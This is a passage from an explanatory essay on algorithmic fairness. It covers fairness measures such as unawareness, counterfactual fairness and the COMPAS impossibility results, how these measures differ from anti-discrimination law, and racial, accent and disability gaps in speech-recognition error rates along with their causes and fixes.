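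This argument assumes that someone knows who is really qualified. It fails if the labels record past prejudice, since a model that copies the prejudice will seem to make few errors. Zafar and colleagues accept this and recommend the impact measure for areas like recruitment and lending, where historical labels may be unreliable. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise describes equal selection rates, or "statistical parity", as the common choice where no objectively correct labels exist.

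Of the three measures, mistreatment fits speech recognition best. A speech recognition model transcribes every speaker instead of selecting some of them, and there is usually a correct transcript, so the natural comparison is how often the model gets words wrong for each group. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong words divided by the number spoken. Selection rates become relevant if someone uses the transcripts to make decisions, as in the call centre that scored its telephone interviews.

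### Leaving out the trait

A developer may try to pass these tests by deleting the protected trait from the inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses this as "fairness through unawareness". This approach guarantees that the model meets the treatment condition, because a model that never receives z must give the same output to two people with the same x. It doesn't guarantee equal selection rates or equal error rates.

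Leaving race out of a model can even create a disparity. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggression. It can observe the car's colour, and aggressive drivers tend to like red. Members of one racial group also tend to like red, though they are no more aggressive on the road and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it will charge members of that group more on average.

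Suppose a car's redness score equals its driver's aggression, plus 2 points if the driver is in group B. If two drivers both have an aggression of 3, the group A driver's car scores 3 and the group B driver's car scores 5. An insurer that sees only the colour passes the treatment test, but it charges the group B driver more for the same driving. An insurer that also knows each driver's group can subtract the 2 points and charge both drivers the same, correct price, but it fails the test because it uses race.

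Feldman and colleagues devised a test for whether disparate impact is possible in a given dataset. They train a second model to guess the protected trait from all the other features. If it can't do better than chance, no model that uses only those features can produce a large gap in selection rates, because its decisions could then be used to guess the trait. Suppose an employer selects 40% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.8. Someone who guesses "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected will be wrong about 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The average error is 45%, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. In general, the average error at a ratio of 0.8 is ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the employer selects.

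Passing this test is strong evidence that a dataset is safe, but failing it is weaker evidence of a problem, because it shows only that some model could produce a disparity from these features, not that the employer's model does.

Despite these problems, unawareness nearly became a legal defence in the United States. According to *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021), the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in 2019 to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they predicted something legitimate and did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms directly. Xiang writes that machine learning researchers widely consider unawareness naive.

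### Counterfactual fairness

The insurance example suggests a different test. Instead of changing a person's race in the model's inputs and leaving the other inputs alone, we could ask what the person's other features would have been if their race had been different, and whether the decision would then have changed. Kusner and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if it wouldn't have. In symbols, for a person with features x in group 0,

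P(ŷ[z := 1] = 1 | x, z = 0) = P(ŷ[z := 0] = 1 | x, z = 0),

where ŷ[z := 1] is the decision the person would have received had they belonged to group 1. The same must hold for people in group 1, with the groups swapped.

To compute this, one needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the trait affects everything else. The calculation has three steps, which work like this for the group B driver whose car scores 5:

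1. Infer the background facts that the trait did not cause. Subtracting 2 from 5 gives an aggression of 3.
2. Change the trait, so that the driver belongs to group A.
3. Recompute whatever depends on the trait, and run the insurer's model again. The car now scores 3.

The colour-only insurer charges less for a colour score of 3 than for a 5, so its prices are not counterfactually fair. The insurer that uses race to correct the colour score calculates an aggression of 3 in both cases, so its prices are counterfactually fair. Both results are the opposite of those from the treatment test.

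A model is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the trait doesn't affect. This is a severe restriction, because race and sex plausibly affect nearly everything on a CV. Even a lender that predicts defaults perfectly will violate counterfactual fairness if members of one group default more often because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. Kusner and colleagues see this as an advantage of the measure, since meeting it stops the lender from passing on an injustice. A lender might reply that it would lose money because of the employers' prejudice.

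Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the whole method. They start from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the departments that were harder to get into. A causal modeller would draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. To test for direct discrimination, the modeller would then change the applicant's sex and keep the department fixed.

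This only makes sense if each arrow is a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others, an assumption known as modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. On their view, sex is a social status, and the expectation that men do mathematics is part of that status, not an effect of a separate thing called sex that would stay the same without it. They compare removing the expectation and keeping sex the same to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how the water behaves, when what remains is no longer water. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that the counterfactual approach may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

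Xiang offers a partial solution by separating two questions about a woman who was not hired. "Would she have been hired if she had been born male?" is very hard to answer, since she might have had a different degree and career, and some would say that he would be a different person. "Would she have been hired if the company had perceived her as a man?" is easier to answer. Researchers approximate the answer by sending employers pairs of similar résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and counting the replies to each.

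I think of these experiments as the part of the counterfactual method that best survives the objection.

If two résumés differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, an employer who replies more often to the man's has responded to the name, whatever sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still dispute most interpretations of such a study, because a name carries all the social meanings of sex. In defense of causal modeling more broadly, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal model at least makes people's assumptions explicit. That is a benefit, but it doesn't help if the assumptions themselves are confused.

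The problem is worse for speech, because the input to an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model has no name or race field to change. A tester could ask two people to read the same sentence, but their voices would differ in many ways, and the tester would have to decide which of those differences to attribute to race.

### Fairness conditions that conflict

COMPAS is software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used accurate figures to reach opposite conclusions about whether the software was biased against Black people. ProPublica reported that it was, because among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of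 the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then in every group

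FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the software rates 80% of reoffenders high risk, and 80% of the people it rates high risk reoffend. It then wrongly rates 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group high risk (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

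| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rates were closer, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the same two 80% figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 21% and 13%.

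Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

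Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If a is the average score of reoffenders and b that of non-reoffenders, then pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. If a and b are the same in both groups, only one value of p can satisfy this equation, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

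These theorems apply only to predictions of a yes-or-no fact that is more common in one group than in another, so they don't account for every disparity. The hiring model above wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people in one group and 40% in the other, but half of each group was qualified, so the theorems don't rule out closing that gap. They also don't explain a gap in speech recognition, because a transcript isn't a yes-or-no prediction and has no base rate.

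### Where the formulas differ from the law

The treatment formula does not account for purpose. A model built to mask deliberate discrimination passes the test as long as it never receives the trait itself, though American law would still count this as disparate treatment. The pedestrian detector that misses Black people fails the test even if nobody intended it to miss them. Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, points out that the legal term "disparate treatment" is imprecise because it covers both explicit use of a category and intentional discrimination through a neutral rule. He prefers to call the first "facial" and the second "intentional".

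The formula fits British law poorly for other reasons. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, argue that computer scientists have wrongly exported an American concern with inputs. A British court considers whether the protected trait was the reason for less favourable treatment. It can find that it was even if the model never received the trait, provided one of the inputs corresponds to it exactly. British courts treated the state retirement age as such a proxy for sex when it differed between men and women. Britain also has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected trait. A model that uses one to become more accurate, without treating anyone in the group less favourably, may be lawful, though Sargeant and Magnusson found no official guidance on this.

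Using a trait such as sex is not always unlawful disparate treatment in the United States. Xiang describes a company whose managers used to promote women less often than equally good men. The company could estimate which women would have been promoted under the standards applied to men, and train its model on the corrected records. The company would use sex to correct the data, but the finished model wouldn't use it to judge anyone. Xiang argues that the law should allow this, but concedes that it is very unclear how the Supreme Court would view a company that did it without a court order.

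The impact ratio has attracted the most criticism. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) complain that computer scientists took one rule of thumb from employment regulation, gave it the name of a whole body of law, and built it into popular software packages. Feldman and colleagues' formula also changed the rule by comparing the minority's selection rate with the majority's, whereas the federal guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group's. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the ratio is 0.6 under the guidelines and 1.67 under the formula, so only the guidelines' ratio falls below four-fifths and indicates a problem.

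The formula's comparison group also comes from whatever dataset the developer has. In court, the parties may argue at length about which group to use. For example, if women say that a fire department discriminates against them when hiring for Brooklyn, the court may have to decide whether to compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues add that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule.

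Some of this criticism is harsh on Feldman and colleagues, who noted that their measure ignored statistical significance and any wider population, and that a disparate impact is not illegal in itself. The criticism applies better to people who later used the formula without these caveats. A statistical gap is only the first of the three steps in an impact claim, and the formula has no terms for the employer's justification or for a less discriminatory alternative. Nachbar calls "disparate impact" a misleading name because the impact merely triggers an inquiry into the employer's reasons. European law also gives statistics a limited role. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that discrimination is a legal concept, but that facts that allow a court to presume discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the other side.

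Recent papers still use the four-fifths rule as shorthand for disparate impact. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes it as the "dominant legal test for adverse impact" in the United States. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) bases its idea of fairness on the European Convention on Human Rights, but reports "Disparate Impact" as a ratio under the American four-fifths rule. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) rightly says that researchers overemphasise the rule, but wrongly says that the Supreme Court endorsed it in Griggs, which was decided seven years before the federal agencies adopted the rule.

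Sargeant and Magnusson propose a fix that starts from an existing measure, conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who are alike in their legitimate features. At Berkeley, that could mean comparing men and women who applied to the same department, and the gap would disappear. Someone still has to decide whether the choice of department is a legitimate feature, which is a legal and moral question. Their own measure, "conditional estimation parity", also accounts for the difference between a person's true probability of an outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the model's estimate of it. A lender may have a good defence for responding to a real difference in risk, but a much weaker one if the difference comes only from its model's errors. Nobody can observe the true probability, however, so the lender has to argue about it from imperfect data.

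Chien and colleagues examined 15 American lawsuits, settlements and regulatory complaints about algorithmic discrimination, including the iTutorGroup case, and identified five problems that researchers could help investigators solve. One is finding an equally accurate model that discriminates less, which the last step of a disparate impact claim requires. Another is measuring the combined effect of several algorithms when one's output feeds into the next. The others are quantifying the impact itself, getting information from companies, and working without records of who belongs to which group.

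The missing records affect every measure described here, because comparing two groups requires knowing, or at least estimating, who is in them. Xiang reports that developers rarely have this information unless the law requires them to collect it, partly because they fear that holding it would expose them to claims of discrimination. A company that avoids recording race for this reason will find it easier to deny disparate treatment, but it will have no direct way to check whether its model has a disparate impact.

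## Why do speech recognisers make more errors for some speakers?

A speech recognition model learns from recordings that people have transcribed. Software first cuts each recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second and measures how loud each slice is at different pitches. The model turns these measurements into a guess at the words. The training procedure then compares the guess with the human transcript and adjusts the model to make the correct words slightly more likely. After hundreds or thousands of hours of speech, the model is good at transcribing voices like those in the recordings, in the style the transcribers used.

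Engineers build recognisers in several ways. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested three kinds:

- A hybrid recogniser has separate parts. An acoustic model matches the recording to speech sounds, a dictionary lists the pronunciations of each word, and a language model estimates from written text which words are likely to follow each other.
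- Wav2vec 2.0 learns patterns from speech without transcripts, and then from 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. It outputs letters directly, and people often run it without a language model.
- Whisper, from OpenAI, learned from 680,000 hours of internet recordings with transcripts. A single network does the work of both the acoustic model and the language model, choosing each piece of text on the basis of the sound and the text so far.

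A speech recogniser can make errors because it matches a sound to the wrong word, or because it rates the correct sentence as unlikely. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes to the errors on African American English.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Researchers line up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, called the reference, and count the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words, then

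WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller tells a pharmacy "I been trying to refill my mama medicine", and the recogniser outputs "I been trying to feel my mom medicine". It has substituted "feel" for "refill" and "mom" for "mama", so two of the eight words are wrong and the word error rate (WER) is 2/8, or 25%.

WER counts the two errors equally, although only "feel" is likely to stop the caller from getting the medicine. Another recogniser might output "I've been trying to refill my mama's medicine". That also has two substitutions and a WER of 25%, but the pharmacist would understand it. WER is a reasonable average measure of how much a recogniser gets wrong, but a poor guide to which errors matter.

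### The 2020 study of five commercial systems

Much recent research on racial gaps in speech recognition builds on *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers used interviews that linguists had recorded and transcribed for other purposes. The 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, D.C. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched those from Black and white speakers by age, gender and snippet length, which left 2,141 snippets from each group, or 19.8 hours in total.

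Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a large gap. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with WERs of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is considered unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

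The word error rate was much higher for Black men (41%) than for Black women (30%), while the gap between white men (21%) and white women (17%) was smaller. The median word error rate also varied by place, from 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington to only 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18%.

To find out why, a linguist counted features of AAE in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets and divided the count by the number of words. This "dialect density" was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the error rates ranked the three places in the same order. Dialect density was also higher for men than for women. Black Americans vary widely in how much AAE they use, and the recognisers made the most errors for those who used it most.

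Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the system responsible, starting with vocabulary, since a recogniser can't output a word outside its vocabulary. They reconstructed each system's vocabulary from all the words it output in the study. Google's contained 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used, so missing words could not explain the gap.

The researchers next considered the language models. The companies keep theirs private, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words a model is choosing between. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 on Black speakers' words and 55 on white speakers', and lower perplexity means the words were easier to predict. This is surprising because GPT-2 was bad at predicting the grammar of African American English. Its perplexity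 was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers' words were probably easier to predict overall because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280).

That left the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Apple's system had a WER of 28% when Black speakers said these phrases and 12% when white speakers did. Microsoft's had 13% and 7%. Averaging the five systems gives about 19% and 10%, so the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers even though the words were the same. (The paper calls the gap "equally large" on these phrases. That is true of the ratio, but in percentage points the gap fell from 16 to 10.)

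This is strong evidence that pronunciation, rhythm and pitch can produce a large gap without differences in grammar. It is weaker evidence that grammar doesn't matter, because the test only included phrases that white speakers had also said, which excluded most sentences with distinctive African American English (AAE) grammar.

The study's Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and its white speakers in California, so some of the gap could be regional. The link with dialect density makes this less likely, as does a study by Wassink and colleagues of four ethnic dialects within the Pacific Northwest. That study also found more errors for AAE speakers, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025).

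### Pronunciation or grammar?

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied the habitual "be", a feature of African American English (AAE) that a comparison of identical phrases would have missed. In AAE, "she be working" means that she usually works, whether or not she is working now. They ran more than 100 hours of AAE through Google's recogniser and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Both made more errors on the habitual "be", and on the words around it, than on other uses of "be". For example, a recogniser may turn "be comin'" into "became", which changes the meaning. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, notes that Google's system did better than DeepSpeech but had the same weakness.

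Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five freely available recognisers on 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 AAE speakers. They compared a feature of pronunciation, dropping the last consonant of a cluster (so "test" becomes "tes'"), with a feature of grammar, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "she happy").

Leaving out the verb raised the WER of the whole utterance more than dropping a consonant did. One reason may be that recognisers insert the missing verb, turning "she happy" into "she is happy". Dropping a consonant mostly led to errors on the word itself, and significantly raised the WER of the utterance in only one of the five recognisers. Mojarad and Tang had wondered whether one error would set off another when both features occurred together. On the whole, the two effects were additive, though the study could not rule out a moderate interaction.

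These results don't show that grammar matters more than pronunciation, because dropped consonants are only one feature of AAE pronunciation and are hard to detect. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide whether a speaker had dropped the consonant, and it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. If many consonants were wrongly marked as dropped or present, the measured effect of dropping them will be smaller than the real one. Together, the three studies suggest that both sound and grammar cause errors, though the best evidence for a large effect is still for sound.

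### Stuttering

Recognisers can also fail speakers whose dialect they handle well. Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested six recognisers on 1,373 utterances by people who stutter and on a synthetic voice reading the same sentences without the stuttering. The average word error rate was 28.1% for the real speakers and 10.5% for the synthetic voice. Whisper did best, with 12.1% and 6.3%.

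A synthetic voice differs from a person in an interview in many ways besides fluency, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of stuttering. The researchers therefore also added artificial stuttering to audiobook recordings, which raised the average WER from 7.1% to 29.5%. Stretching out a sound, as in "aaare", increased errors the most, while a silent pause between words made little difference for most of the recognisers. Real stuttering is more varied than this, but the two experiments have different weaknesses and both found more errors with stuttering.

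### Have better recognisers closed the gaps?

Whether better recognisers close the gap can depend on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose a new recogniser makes half as many errors for everybody. The average error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found would fall from 35% to 17.5% for Black speakers and from 19% to 9.5% for white speakers. The absolute gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to 8, and Black speakers would get better transcripts than white speakers used to. But the relative gap would not change, and Black speakers would still have to correct nearly twice as many words as white speakers.

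Even the absolute gaps between accents have not fallen reliably. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in different accents. For each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. The gap fell significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the best recent system for Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap had started growing again, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

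Error rates for minority accents also varied more from one release to the next. The largest change came with MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of sentences, its WER for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper.

Some of these numbers are worse than what a typical speaker with a minority accent would experience, because Metzger and colleagues chose the worst accent in each set, sometimes from more than twenty. MMS was not meant to replace Whisper, and none of the recordings were of AAE. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gaps will disappear by themselves as models grow. The newest system in the comparison came out in November 2025, so a 2026 model could do better.

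For race and gender, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reanalysed recordings of 593 people giving commands to a smart speaker. They ran three recognisers, including a medium-sized version of Whisper. All three did worse for Black native speakers of English than for any other broad group of speakers. At first, men's error rate also seemed to be about twice women's, but this difference went away when the researchers compared men and women who were alike in ethnicity, age, first language and social background. (The men in the dataset were far more likely to be Black.)

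The gap can be larger still for people with disabilities. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (2026), Choi, Teleki and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Rev AI on people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and on a control group. One recogniser had a word error rate of 4.0% for the control group and 17.5% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, halting phrases.

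| Comparison | Source | WER | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white speakers | Koenecke and colleagues | 35% and 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Black men and Black women | Koenecke and colleagues | 41% and 30% | 11 points | 1.4 |
| White men and white women | Koenecke and colleagues | 21% and 17% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| People who stutter and a fluent synthetic voice | Mujtaba and colleagues | 28.1% and 10.5% | 17.6 points | 2.7 |
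| Non-fluent aphasia and control group | Choi and colleagues | 17.5% and 4.0% | 13.5 points | 4.4 |

The rows come from different recordings and recognisers, so comparing them can't establish which group is worst off. It helps to report each gap both in percentage points and as a ratio, because the two measures can rank gaps differently. The aphasia gap is smaller than the racial gap in points but much larger as a ratio, because the recogniser in the aphasia comparison made so few errors for the control group.

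### What can distort a measured gap

A speaker with many recordings can distort a group's average word error rate (WER). Suppose one speaker in a group of ten supplies 91 recordings with a WER of 50%, and the other nine supply one recording each with a WER of 10%. The average over the 100 recordings is 46.4%, but the average over the ten people is 14%. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend averaging each person's recordings first. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* instead uses a regression with random effects, which accounts for the similarity between recordings of the same person.

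Koenecke and colleagues reported a standard error of only 0.4 points for their 35% average error rate. They seem to have calculated it as if each of their 2,141 snippets came from a different person, although they came from 73 people. A rough correction doesn't threaten their main result. If speakers' error rates typically vary by about 15 points, as Herron and colleagues estimated from other data, the standard error of the 16-point racial gap would be about 3 points.

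**Small groups.** To detect a gap of size δ between two groups, a study needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

speakers in each, where σ is the standard deviation between speakers. The two numbers in brackets correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 15 points and δ = 10 points, this gives Herron and colleagues' figure of about 35 speakers. A gap of 5 points would take about 141. Longer recordings don't help much, because they don't make people any more alike. By this standard, the 2020 study had enough speakers to compare Black and white people, but the 13 from Rochester are too few to say much about Rochester.

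**Recording conditions.** Linguists recorded the Princeville interviews on cassette in 2004 and the others on digital equipment, and Princeville had the highest error rate. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) re-examined the Black speakers' interviews by where the recordings came from, and attributed the poor results to both dialect and recording quality. The 2020 figures therefore probably overstate the effect of dialect alone. But removing every noisy recording can understate the disparity that users experience, because poorer people may have worse microphones and noisier homes when they use the product.

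Transcription conventions can inflate the measured error rate for some speakers. A recogniser might correctly transcribe every word from the caller who said "I been trying to refill my mama medicine". If the human transcriber had changed the reference to "I've been trying to refill my mama's medicine", this correct output would have a word error rate of 25%. Correct output is also counted as wrong if the reference leaves out the repetitions of people who stutter or have aphasia and the recogniser includes them.

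Choi and colleagues measured how much the style of the reference transcript matters by having professional transcribers write three references for each recording. A verbatim reference kept every "um" and false start, a non-verbatim one removed them, and a legal one kept hesitations but tidied some slips. One recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 9.8% against the verbatim references and 17.4% against the non-verbatim ones. The gap in WER between the control group and people with non-fluent aphasia grew from 13.5 to 21.7 points, but the ratio fell from 4.4 to 3.5, so whether the disparity grew depends on how it is measured. Choi and colleagues propose that researchers report the range of WERs across transcript styles instead of a single WER.

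They also cite work by Heuser and colleagues, who found that transcribers' choices of style explained more of the variation in measured gaps for AAE than differences between recognisers did. This casts serious doubt on any single figure for the racial gap, but it does not mean the gap is an illusion. People with aphasia had much higher error rates under all three conventions, and turning an AAE speaker's "refill" into "feel" is an error under any of them.

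Choi and colleagues mention interviews in which older Black adults described changing how they speak so that voice assistants would understand them. A company that measured errors on recordings of its own customers would count these people as successes, and it would have no recordings of people who had given up on voice assistants.

### The decisions behind the gaps

Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers and found that every stage of development, from collecting recordings to selling the product, can disadvantage AAE speakers. Each stage involved a choice that someone made or could have made but didn't.

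Koenecke and colleagues thought that the likely cause of the gap was too little training audio from Black speakers. Audiobooks are popular training data because they are free and come with their text, but few people talk like an audiobook. Developers who choose them for convenience therefore also affect whose speech the model learns. The text used to train language models has a similar problem. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections. Common "quality" filters then remove AAE documents more often than mainstream ones. The filters' developers probably wanted to remove spam and gibberish, and may never have checked what else the filters removed. With so few AAE examples, errors on them have little effect on the average error that training minimises.

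How well a recogniser handles a pronunciation depends partly on its training data, but the builders of a hybrid recogniser also choose which pronunciations go in its dictionary. Mojarad and Tang added forms such as "tes'" to the dictionary of the software they used to align recordings with transcripts, and a company could do the same for its recogniser. Models like Whisper have no such dictionary, so the nearest equivalent is to train them on more varied recordings.

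Vocabulary seems to be the least important cause. The systems in the 2020 study mistranscribed local names, turning "Humboldt" into "humble", but excluding the snippets with difficult place names barely changed the results.

Reference transcripts affect both training and testing. If a company instructs transcribers to write "she is happy" when a speaker says "she happy", the model will learn to add the "is", and a test with references in the same style will count the addition as correct. Some customers may prefer this in captions, but it is an error in a record of what a witness said.

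Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, report that the sound compression used by phone networks degrades women's voices more than men's. They also point out that software has to decide when a speaker has finished. If an engineer sets the permitted pause to suit a typical adult, the software will cut off someone who needs longer to find a word, even if it could have transcribed the rest accurately.

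Finally, developers decide what to test. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English recordings in the technical reports for the systems they studied. Only 12 used recordings chosen to include a variety of accents, and the reports for three of the systems had none of these. Every system was tested on mainstream American English. A developer who runs only the standard tests will notice immediately if a new version gets worse for mainstream speakers, but can unknowingly release one that is far worse for others. This seems the easiest of the decisions to change, since suitable recordings already exist and testing costs much less than training.

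### What extra data and fine-tuning have achieved

The most direct fix is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on the speech it handles badly, but enough of that speech is hard to find. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to find AAE in a larger collection of audio, then fine-tuned a recogniser on that speech. The word error rate for AAE fell by 7.7%, and the disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%.

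Both figures are relative. They would fit, for example, a recogniser whose error rate stayed at 10% for mainstream English and fell from 12.5% to about 11.5% for AAE. A modest improvement for AAE speakers can therefore remove a large part of the gap if the gap is small at first. A recogniser that made twice as many errors for AAE speakers as for mainstream speakers would need a much bigger improvement to remove the same share of the gap.

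Adding more training data of the usual kind may not close the gap between speakers. Mojarad and Tang compared two recognisers built with the same recipe, one trained on 250 hours of data and the other on 2,500, and two others that differed only in size. In each pair, the larger model or the one with more training data had a lower overall WER, but the extra errors from dropped consonants and missing verbs did not consistently shrink. Mojarad and Tang recommend training on speech that contains the particular features a model gets wrong. Equal amounts of data from each dialect may not be enough either. They cite a study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced set still did better on some dialects than others.

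Fine-tuning can also fail to reduce errors. CrisperWhisper is a version of Whisper that its developers fine-tuned to keep hesitations and repetitions, with clinical uses in mind. In Choi and colleagues' test on people with and without aphasia, its word error rate against verbatim reference transcripts was 29.7%, compared with 23.9% for a standard large version of Whisper.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied how speech recognition errors affect software that rates tutors' teaching from transcripts of their speech. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors on the quality of their teaching talk when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared with automatic transcripts because the recogniser made more errors on Black tutors' speech. Fine-tuning the recogniser on Black speech reduced both the errors and their effect on the ratings, but did not eliminate either.

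## Can a system without a mind discriminate intentionally?

Amazon's recruiting tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges, but no one has reported that its engineers intended this. According to *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), they began work in 2014 at a company whose software engineers were overwhelmingly male, and Amazon dropped the project about a year later.

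A simplified version of this case is a good test of the competing views about intent. An employer trains a hiring model on ten years of its own decisions. The model receives the names of applicants' colleges but not their sex, and it takes ten points off the score of anyone who attended either of two women's colleges. No person chose this deduction. A woman who loses an interview because of it wants to sue for disparate treatment, because the employer could not then defend the deduction as a business necessity.

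### Intent belongs to people

Kleinberg and colleagues divide hiring software into two programs. The "trainer" searches past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome, and the "screener" uses that rule to score applicants. People choose the outcome, the features and the training procedure, including the training examples. The screener has "no ulterior motives", and these choices determine it more or less mechanically, so any discrimination in it must come from one of them.

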